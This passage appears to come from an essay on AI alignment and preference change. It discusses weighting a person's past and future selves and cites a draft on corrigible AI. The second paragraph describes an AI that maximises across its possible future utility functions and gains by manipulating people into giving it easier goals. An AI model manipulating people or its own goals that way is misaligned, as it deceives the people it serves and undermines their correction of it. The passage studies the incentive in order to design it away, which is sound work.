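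An AI could instead weight each self by how it came to be, giving little weight to a self that the AI had produced by manipulation. Pettigrew's averages allow this, but the choice of weights then depends on a judgement about manipulation. Carroll and colleagues add that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice, and that a person who reconsiders them at every decision may make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that we can separate the weights from the preferences. Bob's horror of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much a future believer's happiness should count.

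Weighting can also leave an AI with a reason to manipulate people. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* considers an AI that maximises across all the utility functions it might come to have, so that it will let people change its goals. Such an AI gains by manipulating people into giving it goals that are easier to score highly on. The draft suggests penalising utility functions that assign higher values. If designers applied a similar penalty to human preferences, the AI would get no credit when Ana's evenings rose from 6 to 10 because her tastes had changed. But it would also get no credit for Vera's new love of opera.
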